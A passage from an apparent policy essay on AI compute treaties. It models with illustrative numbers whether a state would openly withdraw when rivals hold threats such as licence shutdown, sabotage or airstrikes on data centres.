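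States could also sabotage each other's equipment by hacking or physical attack, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's "mutual assured AI malfunction" relies on this. Critics doubt that it would deter states. Kellerman cites an article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney whose title says that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". But even unreliable sabotage could make a government afraid to give notice of withdrawal.

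How much it would matter depends on how likely the attack is and how long the damage lasts. Let *a* be the chance that the others carry out their threat after a state gives notice, and *f* the share of the resulting loss that proves lasting. Then

Open withdrawal = *V* − *af*(*V* − *v*)

In the basic example (*V* = 100, *v* = 20), covert preparation is worth 52, so giving notice is better when *a* × *f* is below 0.6. The numbers in the next table are also invented.

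| Threat after notice | *a* | *f* | Open withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown | 0.9 | 1.0 | 28 |
| Shutdown, with half the loss recovered through talks | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Airstrike on the data centres | 0.2 | 1.0 | 84 |
| Occasional sabotage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Persistent sabotage | 0.9 | 0.8 | 42 |

The airstrike looks mild here only because the government thinks it unlikely. If a strike also started a war and cost the state 200 instead of 80, open withdrawal would be worth 60, still slightly more than cheating. After an actual strike, *a* for any visible site might rise to 0.9, and the value of open withdrawal would become negative, which fits what Iraq did.

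If rivals could persistently sabotage a state's chips, removing the remote shutdown switch would do little to make it safe for that state to give notice of withdrawal, because the state would still face a threat nearly as bad. A rival that had lost its licence veto would also have more reason to use sabotage, since it would no longer have a milder option. Unlike a licence, sabotage works only on sites the attacker can find or reach, so the leaving state would have a stronger reason to move its chips out of declared buildings before giving notice.

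Members could promise not to sabotage a state during its notice period, but the promise would be hard to check. If a data centre's cooling system fails three weeks after a government gives notice, the cause may be an attack or a bad pump, and the government will probably suspect an attack. A shutdown caused by withholding a licence is easier to attribute, because everyone knows who refused to sign the licence. If the other members are good at sabotage, a withdrawing state could be safer if they also have a shutdown power, provided they may use it only after a public finding of breach and it gives them enough confidence to refrain from sabotage.
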